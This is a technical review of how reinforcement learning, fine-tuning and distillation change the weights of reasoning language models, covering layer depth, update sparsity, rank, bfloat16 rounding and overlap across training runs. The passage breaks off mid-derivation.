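# Where in depth reinforcement learning and distillation change the weights of reasoning models

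## What is compared: reasoning training, weight differences and depth

A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek-R1, is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought, often with checking and backtracking, before it gives an answer. Developers take a language model already trained on trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and train it further, either by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, or by having it imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model. This further training normally keeps the same architecture and changes only the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model computes. Anyone with both sets of weights can subtract the old from the new to see how much changed, and where.

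"Where" mostly means depth, the position in the stack of layers through which a language model passes text. Training might have put the new behaviour into some layers, such as the middle ones, and left the rest nearly unchanged. If so, developers could train only those layers or copy them from one model to another. Whether the change appears concentrated in this way depends a good deal on what one measures.

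### Layers and their matrices

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and sends it through the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream: each layer takes it as input, computes something and adds the result back. With $x_{\ell}$ for the vector after layer $\ell$, one layer computes

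$$h = x_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(x_{\ell-1})), \qquad x_{\ell} = h + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)).$$

Attention moves information between tokens using four matrices. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ together determine how much information the current token receives from each earlier one. The value matrix $W_V$ determines what information it receives, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the result back into the running vector.

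The feed-forward network (FFN) then works on each token separately. Its usual form is SwiGLU, which *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes as standard in the Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families. In SwiGLU, the up matrix expands the vector, the gate matrix produces a multiplier for each expanded coordinate, and the down matrix shrinks the product to the original width. These three matrices and the four attention matrices hold almost all of a layer's weights. Each normalisation step, which rescales the vector to a standard size, adds a short list of scaling weights.

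Two large matrices lie outside the stack. The embedding turns tokens into vectors at the start, and the output head turns the last vector into a probability for every possible next token. Small models often use one matrix for both jobs. Among the dense models in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), only those with up to 4 billion parameters do this. In these models, any change to the output head also changes the embedding, the model's first step.

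The same report lists models of 28 to 94 layers. Layer 20 is in the last third of the shallowest model but the first third of the deepest, so layer numbers alone can't be compared across models. Early, middle and late mean the first, second and last third of the layers, unless a study defines them differently. Some newer designs also don't fit the list of seven matrices. Mixture-of-experts models replace the single feed-forward network with many parallel ones (128 in Qwen3, of which each token uses eight). Qwen3.5, as *ArchSpace* (2026) describes it, repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier text, followed by one layer of full attention. Neighbouring layers in such a model may differ because of their type rather than their depth.

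Because of the additive design, changing the weights of layer 5 changes the input to every later layer. The outputs of those layers then change even if training never touched their weights, so a change in a layer's activity is not evidence that its own weights changed.

### Who writes the text, and what scores it

Four training methods recur in this literature. They can be told apart by the source of the text the model learns from and the signal that scores it. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) sort the methods in much the same way in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*.

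| Method | Who writes the text | What scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | people or other models, in advance | the fixed text itself, token by token |
| Offline distillation | a stronger teacher model, in advance | the teacher's text, token by token |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | the model in training | an automatic check, usually once per answer |
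| On-policy distillation | the model in training | a teacher model, token by token |

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each next token in a fixed example. If $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model's probabilities, $x$ for the prompt and $y^*$ for the example answer, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}).$$

Offline distillation uses the same formula. The only difference is that a teacher wrote $y^*$, and for reasoning models that means long worked solutions.

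In RLVR the model writes its own answer $y$ and a program checks it, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward and the second term penalises drift away from a fixed reference model; some variants set $\beta$ to zero and drop it. GRPO, the most used algorithm, samples a group of answers to one problem and scores each against the group: reward minus the group's mean, divided by its standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every score is zero and the checker teaches the model nothing on that problem. One score also has to serve for the whole answer, which may run to thousands of tokens.

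On-policy distillation keeps the student's own text but replaces the checker with a teacher. At every token of the student's answer, training compares the two models' probabilities for the next token and reduces the gap:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\sum_t D\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

with $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $D$ for a measure of distance between probability distributions. The method shares its source of text with RLVR and its token-by-token signal with supervised fine-tuning. That makes it useful as a test case. If RLVR and fine-tuning leave different marks on the weights, on-policy distillation can help show whether the text or the signal is responsible.

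Released models often combine several of these. The Qwen Team trained its flagship Qwen3 models first on long chains of thought by supervised fine-tuning, then by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, then through two more stages of mixed fine-tuning and general reinforcement learning. Its smaller models learned from the larger ones by both kinds of distillation. Subtracting a base model's weights from a finished model's gives the combined change from every stage, so the result depends heavily on which starting model is used. The small model DeepScaleR, for example, was trained with GRPO from a model that DeepSeek had already produced by distillation into Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Yu and colleagues found that the distillation moved the weights by 11.9% of their original size and the reinforcement learning by 0.07%. The difference between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepScaleR therefore comes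 almost entirely from distillation, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to reinforcement learning.

### Measures of change

The basic object is the weight difference, taken matrix by matrix:

$$\Delta W = W_{\mathrm{trained}} - W_{\mathrm{start}}.$$

The relative norm measures its size. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and for any collection $B$ of matrices (one layer, say, or the whole model)

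$$r(B) = \left(\frac{\sum_i (\Delta W_i)^2}{\sum_i (W_{\mathrm{start},i})^2}\right)^{1/2},$$

where $i$ runs over every entry of every matrix in $B$. For a single matrix this is simply $\|\Delta W\|_F / \|W_{\mathrm{start}}\|_F$.

The denominator can mislead. A layer that starts with large weights shows a smaller relative norm for the same absolute change.

Update sparsity is the share of entries that did not change:

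$$s(B) = \frac{\text{number of entries in } B \text{ with } |\Delta W_i| \le \epsilon}{\text{number of entries in } B}.$$

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-5}$. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, prefer a test that scales with the weight, because most models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which rounding can erase a change that is small relative to the weight. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) puts the size below which a change can be lost at roughly 1/256 of the weight. As Mukherjee and colleagues point out, a sparse update does not make the model sparse, because most of the unchanged weights are not zero.

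Rank describes the shape of a change. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each a single pattern across rows multiplied by a single pattern across columns. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_m$ give the strength of each piece, and the rank is the number that are not zero. Since rounding noise makes nearly every singular value slightly positive, Yu and colleagues count only those above a hundred-thousandth of the largest. This is the numerical rank, which they report as a share of the maximum $m$. The singular-value energy of the top $k$ pieces,

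$$e_k = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_m^2},$$

tells how much of the change those few pieces carry. A related number, the stable rank $\|\Delta W\|_F^2/\sigma_1^2$, is close to 1 when one piece dominates and grows as the energy spreads out.

Other measures concern which entries inside a matrix changed. One is the share of changed entries that are principal weights, the entries that are largest in a low-rank approximation of the starting matrix. If principal weights make up 10% of the matrix, chance alone predicts a share of 10%. The same calculation can compare two training runs by finding the share of entries changed in one run that also changed in the other. Spectral drift instead compares the singular values of the whole matrix before and after training, to show whether its overall structure changed.

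A depth profile plots relative norm or update sparsity layer by layer. It is the only one of these tools that compares layers directly.

### Three updates to a four-layer model

Take a toy model of four layers and pretend that each holds a single 4×4 matrix, which makes 64 weights in all. Every weight starts at +2.5 or −2.5. Each matrix then has Frobenius norm 10, and the whole model has norm 20. Now consider three possible results of training:

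- Update A adds 0.1 to all sixteen weights of layer 3 and touches nothing else.
- Update B adds 0.05 to every weight in the model.
- Update C adds 0.1 to the four diagonal weights of each layer.

The squared changes sum to 0.16 in each case, so all three updates have norm 0.4.

| | Update A | Update B | Update C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative norm, whole model | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Relative norm, layers 1 to 4 | 0, 0, 4%, 0 | 2% in each | 2% in each |
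| Update sparsity, whole model | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Update sparsity, layers 1 to 4 | 100%, 100%, 0%, 100% | 0% in each | 75% in each |
| Rank of each changed matrix | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Energy in the top singular direction | 100% | 100% | 25% |

A and C have the same size and the same sparsity over the whole model, but A changes only one layer while C changes all of them. Finding that three quarters of the weights did not change is therefore no evidence about depth. B and C have the same norm in every layer, but B changes every weight and C only a quarter of them. B is also dense and low-rank while C is sparse and full-rank, so sparsity and low rank do not imply each other.

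An update confined to one layer need not have a low rank either. Flipping the signs of some entries in update A can make its four rows orthogonal, which raises its rank from one to four without changing its size, sparsity or location. Size is also independent of the other properties, since multiplying any of the updates by ten changes only the relative norms.

An update can have full numerical rank even when nearly all of its energy lies in one direction, which resolves an apparent contradiction in the literature. For example, if we add a further 0.0001 to the diagonal of each matrix in update B, the numerical rank under Yu and colleagues' test rises from one to four, the maximum, but the top direction still carries over 99.999% of the energy.

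Real updates show several of these combinations. Mukherjee and colleagues found RL updates that were sparse, present in nearly every layer and at 99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum rank, much like update C. Yu and colleagues also found full numerical rank in on-policy distillation, but in their main example the 16 leading directions of a typical matrix held 29% of the energy, so calling the update "full-rank" without adding this would be misleading. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes an update closer to B in a chess-playing language model. Reinforcement learning changed all 40 layers by comparable amounts, but a single direction accounted for 89% of the change in the matrix that changed most. An update can also be both dense and small. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026), only 2 of 339 weight arrays in Qwen2.5-7B were identical before and after instruction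 tuning, yet the average relative change stayed below 5% in six of the eight model families compared.

### Changed, responsible, needed

A depth profile shows which layers changed. People usually want to know something else, and the literature often runs three questions together:

- Which layers did training change?
- Which of those changes produce the new behaviour?
- Which layers does the behaviour need in order to run?

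Subtracting one model's weights from another's shows only which weights changed. To find out which changes produce the behaviour, researchers have to intervene, for example by copying a few trained layers into another model or by repeating the training with most layers frozen. To find out which layers the behaviour depends on, they disable layers in the finished model and check how its performance changes.

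The toy model shows how these questions can have different answers. Under update B, all four layers change equally, but layer 2's change might account for the whole gain in reasoning, and the flat depth profile would not show this. Under update A, layer 1 does not change, but it may still do basic processing that the model needs to form a sentence. If so, disabling it would destroy the model's reasoning along with everything else.

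Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, compared base models with their trained descendants in three model families. They measured how far each layer's weights had moved and how far its internal activity had shifted relative to the rest of the network. Across layers, the median correlation between the two was −0.014. They then copied blocks of layers from reasoning models into ordinary instruction-tuned models. In all 18 comparisons, blocks chosen by the shift in activity gave higher accuracy on mathematics than equally wide blocks placed at the peaks of weight change. Weight change was spread across the layers in these models, so its peaks may have been small, which makes the blocks placed there somewhat easy to outperform. Even so, the amount of weight change was a poor guide to which layers were worth copying.

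In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained one layer at a time with the others frozen. They measured each layer's "layer contribution", the fraction of the full reinforcement-learning gain recovered by training that layer alone. Middle layers had the highest contributions. But training a layer alone can concentrate changes in it that would otherwise be spread across several layers, so its contribution may not reflect its role when all layers are trained together.

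In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) examined which layers the behaviour needs. They set all seven matrices of one layer to zero, so that only the running vector passed through, and tested the model on mathematics problems. A few layers proved critical, and they were largely the same in the base model and its instruction-tuned, distilled and RLVR-trained versions. Their importance predates the reasoning training, so it can't be used to locate where that training had its effect.

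Researchers who edit facts in language models ran into the same problem earlier. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They garbled the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", restored the internal vectors at a few layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. The layers where restoration worked best were not the best places to overwrite the fact, as would be expected if the fact were stored there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. The average success score for edits was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. Single facts are much simpler than long chains of thought, so the parallel is only suggestive, but it is a reason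 for care with any experiment in which changing one layer turns out to be enough, because the same change might have worked at other layers.

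## How many weights change in released models

Reinforcement learning usually leaves more than half of a released model's weights unchanged, or close enough to their starting values to count as unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning usually leaves less than a fifth unchanged by the same standard. Three surveys of public checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) support this broad contrast, but their figures for the same model can differ by more than 20 percentage points, and some models don't follow the pattern.

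### Three surveys of public models

Mukherjee and colleagues published the earliest survey in May 2025. They compared ten trained models with the models they had started from, and counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. By that measure, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. The share was 86.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. In three models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% of the weights stayed the same.

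Only some of this is evidence about reasoning training. Four of the survey's seven algorithms, DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, are preference-tuning methods. They train a model on a fixed collection of answers marked as better or worse, so the model writes nothing during training and no program checks a solution. Six of the ten models come from these methods, including the two that kept the most weights unchanged, 96.0% and 95.2%. The other four models, which kept between 68.5% and 86.0% of theirs, learned from their own sampled answers through PPO, the newer but related GRPO, or PRIME, which also scores the steps within an answer.

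In November 2025, Zhu and colleagues reported that 36.3% to 91.7% of the weights were unchanged in twelve models trained with RLVR, one of them their own. In three fine-tuned models, 0.6% to 18.8% were unchanged. The figure was 2.8% for one of these three, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was trained by offline distillation.

Klear-Reasoner-8B and the UniReason models provide the most informative comparisons in this survey. Fine-tuning left 0.6% of Klear-Reasoner-8B's weights unchanged, while the reinforcement learning that followed left 69.5% unchanged. The UniReason models are two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base trained separately on mathematics. Fine-tuning left 18.8% of the weights unchanged in one copy, and RLVR left 68.3% unchanged in the other. The two copies performed about equally well on mathematics, so the gap can't be due to one having learned more.

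The share of weights left unchanged also seems to depend on the starting model. All five RLVR models that began from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B kept between 36% and 54% of their weights unchanged, while the seven that began from larger models kept between 62% and 92%. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise noticed that larger models in a family tend to keep more of their weights. The highest figure in Zhu and colleagues' survey belongs to a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, possibly in part because each token trains only a few of its experts.

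In June 2026, Wu, Li and colleagues added a third survey in *Sparsity Curse*, again using the fixed threshold of 0.00001. In this survey, the ranges for RL and fine-tuned models overlap. Six of the seven RL models left 70.3% to 85.7% of their weights unchanged, but the seventh, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-GPG, left only 46.5% unchanged. Of the six models they class as fine-tuned, four left 2.3% to 12.1% unchanged, while Satori-SFT-7B left 21.8% and MiniMath 60.4%. Wu and colleagues don't explain the GPG or MiniMath results.

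Mukherjee and colleagues had already found exceptions in both directions. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same after fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, but under 8% did in Zephyr-7b-beta after DPO on text unlike its own. They concluded that the number of weights that change depends more on how closely the training text resembles what the model would write than on whether the algorithm counts as reinforcement learning.

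But released models also differ in learning rate, which scales the size of each training step. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026) lists the learning rates behind the checkpoints in Mukherjee and colleagues' survey, and the median was 0.000005 for fine-tuning but 0.0000005 for reinforcement learning and preference tuning. That tenfold difference could account for much of the contrast, since *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* identifies the learning rate as the main control on how many weights change. It probably doesn't explain all of it. The developers of mistral-orpo-beta used a rate of 0.000008, higher than the Tulu developers used for fine-tuning, and 76.9% of the model's weights still didn't change.

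### Two figures for one checkpoint

Three models appear in both of the later surveys:

| Share of weights unchanged | Zhu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (distillation) | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | 53.8% | 77.4% |
| DeepCoder (reinforcement learning) | 45.5% | 70.3% |

The surveys probably disagree because they test for change differently. Zhu and colleagues count a weight as changed if it differs by more than 0.1% of its value, which in bfloat16 includes any difference between the stored values. Wu and colleagues count it only if it differs by more than 0.00001. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0000076 apart, so a weight of that size can move to the next stored value and count as changed in Zhu's survey but not in Wu's. Above about 0.002, any stored change is larger than 0.00001, so the tests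 agree. If both checkpoints are in bfloat16, the fixed threshold can therefore raise the share of weights counted as unchanged but never lower it.

Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR changes the smallest weights more often than expected by chance, and a fixed threshold misses these changes. Distillation moved the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B so much further that the choice of test makes little difference for that model.

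Neither survey applied both tests to DeepScaleR or DeepCoder, but Mukherjee and colleagues ran a similar comparison on other models by repeating their count with smaller thresholds. Lowering the threshold from 0.00001 to 0.00000001 reduced the unchanged share of weights from 96.0% to 71.8% in Eurus-7b-kto and from 80.8% to 52.5% in the PPO model. These differences are as large as those in the table. In their GRPO mathematics model, however, the share fell only from 68.5% to 68.1%, so no single correction would convert one survey's results into the other's.

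The three on-policy models in this recount kept 52.5% to 75.3% of their weights unchanged at the smallest threshold, well within Zhu and colleagues' range. The recount did not include DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so its 86.0% could also be too high. It did include mistral-orpo-alpha, a preference-tuned model absent from the main survey, which kept only 53.2% unchanged even at the looser threshold, so the often-quoted minimum of 68.5% depends on which models the main survey included.

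### Longer training changes more weights

The share of weights that change in a released model depends on when its developers stopped training. Wu and colleagues followed two models from the EvolLM project, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, through successive checkpoints of PPO training. In both, the share of unchanged weights fell gradually while accuracy rose and fell, so the number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much a model's reasoning has improved.

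The longest runs in Zhu and colleagues' survey fit this trend. Nvidia trained its ProRL models from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in a run of over 3,000 steps. Training left 38.4% of the weights unchanged in the first version and 36.3% in the second, compared with 45.5% to 53.8% in the three other RLVR models that started from the same model. Run length may not be the only reason, because the ProRL data mixed mathematics and code with science, logic puzzles and instruction following, while the other three models each trained on a single subject.

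Zhu and colleagues also tracked their own training run from that starting model. Between updates 240 and 1,200, the number of changed weights grew, but the rows and columns with the most changes stayed largely the same.

This also helps reconcile two very different measurements of sparsity. *AuroraRL* (2026) compares successive steps of reinforcement learning and finds that under 1% of weights change per step, over 800 steps. Later steps mostly change weights that earlier steps had already changed, and some changes cancel out. If each step changed a different 1%, training would reach every weight within 100 steps. Mukherjee and colleagues examined 21 checkpoints from a PRIME run and estimated that 72% of the weights never changed, 8% changed and then returned to their original values, and 20% ended up different.

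It is unclear how far the share of unchanged weights would fall with more training. In the PRIME run it levelled off near 80%. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that duration matters mainly early on, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for over 8,000 steps, more than 20 times as many as PRIME, and still kept 86.0% of its weights unchanged. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a far larger model, and *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* lists its learning rate as undisclosed. In the ProRL results, the share for a small model fell below 40%, at least by the stricter test.

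### Separate runs change many of the same weights

Four studies found that two runs from the same starting model change more of the same weights than chance predicts, so the changed positions are not purely accidents of each run.

Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO with two random seeds, then on two datasets. As a harder test, they compared a DPO model with a PRIME model, both trained from Eurus-2-7B-SFT. Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with different data and algorithms. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports on five GRPO runs from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B-Base, one each in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks. Wu and colleagues compared DeepScaleR with DeepCoder.

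| Runs compared | Changed positions shared with the other run | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues: two seeds | 61% | 37% |
| Same study: two datasets | 27% and 67% | 15% and 37% |
| Same study: DPO and PRIME | 59% and 33% | 23% and 13% |
| Zhu and colleagues: five RLVR models | about 71–75% | about 54–64% |
| *To Mix or To Merge*: five domains | about 62–65% | about 30% |
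| Wu and colleagues: DeepScaleR and DeepCoder | 81% and 62% | 30% and 23% |

The table gives two figures where the runs changed different numbers of weights, because the shared positions are then a larger fraction of one run's total than of the other's. The shares for Zhu and colleagues and for *To Mix or To Merge* are converted from the Jaccard overlap $J$, which is the number of positions changed in both runs divided by the number changed in at least one. The conversion, $2J/(1+J)$, assumes that both runs change equally many weights. Zhu and colleagues reported a $J$ of 0.55 to 0.60, against 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. *To Mix or To Merge* reported 0.45 to 0.48 for its five domains, against 0.18 by chance.

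Zhu and colleagues describe the changed positions as highly consistent across runs, but the overlap they report exceeds chance by the smallest proportion in the table. Their models changed so many weights that unrelated runs would have shared more than half of their changed positions.

The chance figures are also calculated as if every weight were equally likely to change. In bfloat16, the stored values of small weights change more easily, so two runs that share only their starting model would still overlap more than this baseline. A fairer baseline would compare weights of similar size.

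Rounding may not be the only reason for the overlap. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, measured how sensitive a model's own output probabilities are to each weight. For weight $\theta_i$ this is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right],$$

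which depends on the model and the prompts but not on any reward or teacher. They proved that a weight with low sensitivity must also have a small average gradient, as long as the training signal is not too large. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, before any training, the 1% of weights with the highest sensitivity included 47.4% of those with the largest gradients, where chance would give 1%. Two runs with different rewards would thus tend to push hardest on the same weights. That makes shared positions plausible but does not prove the point, because the optimizer rescales gradients before it changes anything.

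Zhu and colleagues tested the role of the starting weights more directly by rotating the value and output matrices of one layer in Qwen3-4B-Base, which changed the weights but not the layer's output. After training, the changed positions in that layer matched those of an unmodified run no better than chance, while the overlap in unrotated layers stayed high. Which positions change therefore depends on the starting values of the weights, not only on what the model computes.

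### The same positions, but different directions

Two runs can change the same weights and still move them in different directions. The usual measure of direction is the cosine similarity of the two weight differences,

$$\cos(\Delta_1,\Delta_2) = \frac{\sum_i \Delta_{1,i}\,\Delta_{2,i}}{\|\Delta_1\|\,\|\Delta_2\|},$$

which is 1 for updates in the same direction, −1 for opposite ones and 0 for orthogonal ones. Wu and colleagues calculated it layer by layer for two pairs of RL models: DeepScaleR with RLinf-math-1.5B, and two models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In both pairs, the two updates to the same layer were nearly orthogonal almost throughout.

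Two updates can have a large overlap and a cosine near zero, because overlap ignores signs. Suppose two runs change the same four weights by equal amounts, the first by (+, +, +, +) and the second by (+, −, +, −). They share every position, but the two agreements cancel the two disagreements, so the cosine is zero. We would expect similar cancellation between unrelated updates to a large matrix. With random signs on a million shared positions and changes of equal size, the cosine would typically be around 0.001. A plausible reading is that the starting model largely determines which weights can visibly change, while the data, the rewards and chance determine which way they move.

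*To Mix or To Merge* contains both findings in one set of runs. At the positions two runs share, the cosine similarity between their updates is positive but modest. It is somewhat higher among mathematics, coding and science than between these and the other two domains. The estimates are rough because they come from compressing each update to 256 numbers, which alone introduces an error of about 0.06 in a single comparison.

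The weight updates of two RL models can have a high cosine because the models share part of their training. *ACLArena* (2026) describes a Qwen3-8B-Base model trained on four domains one after another. Measured from the base model, the updates for online shopping and instruction following had a cosine of 0.98, because the second update included the first. When each reinforcement learning stage's change was measured separately, no pair had a cosine above 0.004 in absolute value.

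Near-orthogonality is common but not universal among RL updates, and DeepScaleR and DeepCoder fit the pattern less well. Wu and colleagues found that 18.45% of all weights changed in both models, but only 1.92% moved in opposite directions. That is about a tenth of the shared positions, compared with about half for unrelated updates, so the cosine for this pair is probably well above zero. The reason is unclear. Agentica trained both models with similar recipes, but according to its model card, *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, DeepCoder started from the distilled Qwen model, not from DeepScaleR.

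A low cosine between two weight updates does not by itself show that they are different solutions. Wu and colleagues interpret orthogonal updates as different "shortcuts" to the same ability, partly because merging such models lowered their accuracy. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports on runs that used the same supervised objective with two different seeds and trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen model. The updates had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.36, mostly because the adapters started from different random values. Yet blending the two updates caused no appreciable loss in performance, which suggests that they had reached essentially the same solution.

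## Why most weights appear unchanged after reinforcement learning

Most weights look unchanged after reinforcement learning largely because their changes are too small to show up in bfloat16. Rounding can't fully explain this, since small changes in a consistent direction would eventually add up to visible ones. Researchers disagree about what else is responsible. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute it to the training text, which resembles what the model would already write. Zhu and colleagues argue that the pretrained weights steer training towards particular positions, and that rounding hides the weaker changes elsewhere.

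### Text close to the model's own

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the KL penalty and gradient clipping (which shrinks unusually large gradients), both of which developers use to keep a model from drifting. Neither had much effect on how many weights changed. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO, 69.8% of the weights stayed unchanged with the KL penalty and 68.8% without it. Earlier supervised fine-tuning can't be the cause either, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero had none and most of its weights also stayed unchanged.

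The remaining possible cause was the text used for training. In one Qwen model, fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers had already left as many weights unchanged as reinforcement learning did. RAFT++, which repeats the cycle of sampling answers, keeping the correct ones and fine-tuning on them, left 69.4% of the weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability.

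The finding is more convincing than the explanation. Developers train nearly all these models with Adam, an optimizer that changes each weight by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ a running average of the weight's gradient, $v$ a running average of the squared gradient and $\varepsilon$ a tiny constant. If every gradient shrinks tenfold, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ shrink together and the step barely changes. Text that produces small gradients therefore need not produce small steps. This may also be why clipping matters so little, since it only rescales gradients.

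Zero gradients do not explain why most weights appear unchanged. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of GRPO, even though about 99% of the bfloat16 values stay the same.

Familiar text could still matter if it makes successive updates cancel out. The model's own answers may push a weight back and forth, while solutions by another author may push it repeatedly in the same direction. Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure this cancellation. On-policy distillation is one way to test the role of the text.

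### Rounding by hand

A bfloat16 number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Seven bits give 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next. For a weight with $2^e \le |w| < 2^{e+1}$, neighbouring values are therefore

$$u = 2^{e-7}$$

apart. Rounding picks the nearest value, so a weight that starts exactly on a stored value has to move by more than $u/2$ before the stored value changes.

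A weight of about 0.01 lies between $2^{-7}$ (0.0078) and $2^{-6}$ (0.0156), where the spacing between stored values is $2^{-14}$, or about 0.000061. Training has to move the weight by more than 0.00003 to change its stored value, so an accumulated change of 0.00002 has no visible effect. For a weight of about 0.001, the spacing is $2^{-17}$, or about 0.0000076, and the same change moves it by about three stored values.

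This finer spacing is why a fixed threshold of 0.00001 can miss real changes to small weights. In an extreme case that Zhu and colleagues give, 0.000001 and 0.000002 count as equal, although one is twice the other and they are about 134 stored values apart. Their own 0.1% test counts a weight as unchanged only if

$$|\hat{w}-w| \le 10^{-3}\,\max(|w|,|\hat{w}|),$$

with $w$ for the value before training and $\hat{w}$ for the value after it. Neighbouring bfloat16 values differ by at least about 0.39% of the larger one, so no stored change escapes it. But no test on a bfloat16 file can recover changes that rounding removed before the developers saved it.

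Rounding easily explains why so few weights change in a single step. Adam's step is usually about as large as the learning rate, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* proves that it can't exceed

$$\eta\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_2}},$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the two running averages forget. This is ten times the learning rate with the usual default settings and 1.41 times with those common for large language models. In five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the median weight had a size between 0.010 and 0.018. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight of 0.01 needs about ten typical steps in the same direction to reach the next stored value.

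A whole training run is harder to explain. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, called the master weights, in the 32-bit format float32 and rounds it to bfloat16 only to run the model. Small steps therefore add up in the master weights even while the rounded copy stays the same. Four hundred steps of 0.000001 in one direction would total 0.0004, enough to move a weight of 0.01 by more than six bfloat16 values. If each step went up or down at random, the typical total would be only $\sqrt{400} \times 0.000001 = 0.00002$, and about seven in eight weights of that size would look unchanged.

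Rounding can hide a weight's changes over hundreds of steps only if the steps mostly cancel out. Supervised fine-tuning usually uses a learning rate ten times that of reinforcement learning, so it could visibly change more weights even when both train on equally familiar text. At the higher rate, the random steps would typically add up to 0.0002, which is more than three times the gap between neighboring stored values.

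### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues point out that their training software keeps the optimizer's running averages and gradient sums in float32, so precision alone can't explain the sparsity. They propose that it comes from three "gates": a limit on how far each step can move the model, the influence of the pretrained weights on the direction of the update, and finally rounding.

The limit is on the KL divergence between the model's probabilities before and after one step. A policy-gradient step raises the probability of rewarded answers that the model already produces, instead of pulling the model towards text it is unlikely to produce. If the step is small enough, the divergence stays below some budget $K$. Algorithms without an explicit KL penalty still have such a limit because they clip the ratio between the new and old probabilities, which is consistent with the small effect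 of the KL penalty in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment.

To turn the budget into a limit on the weights, Zhu and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how strongly small weight changes affect the model's output probabilities. For a small step $\Delta\theta$, the KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$. If $F$ has a curvature of at least $\mu > 0$ in every direction the step can take, the change to any one matrix satisfies

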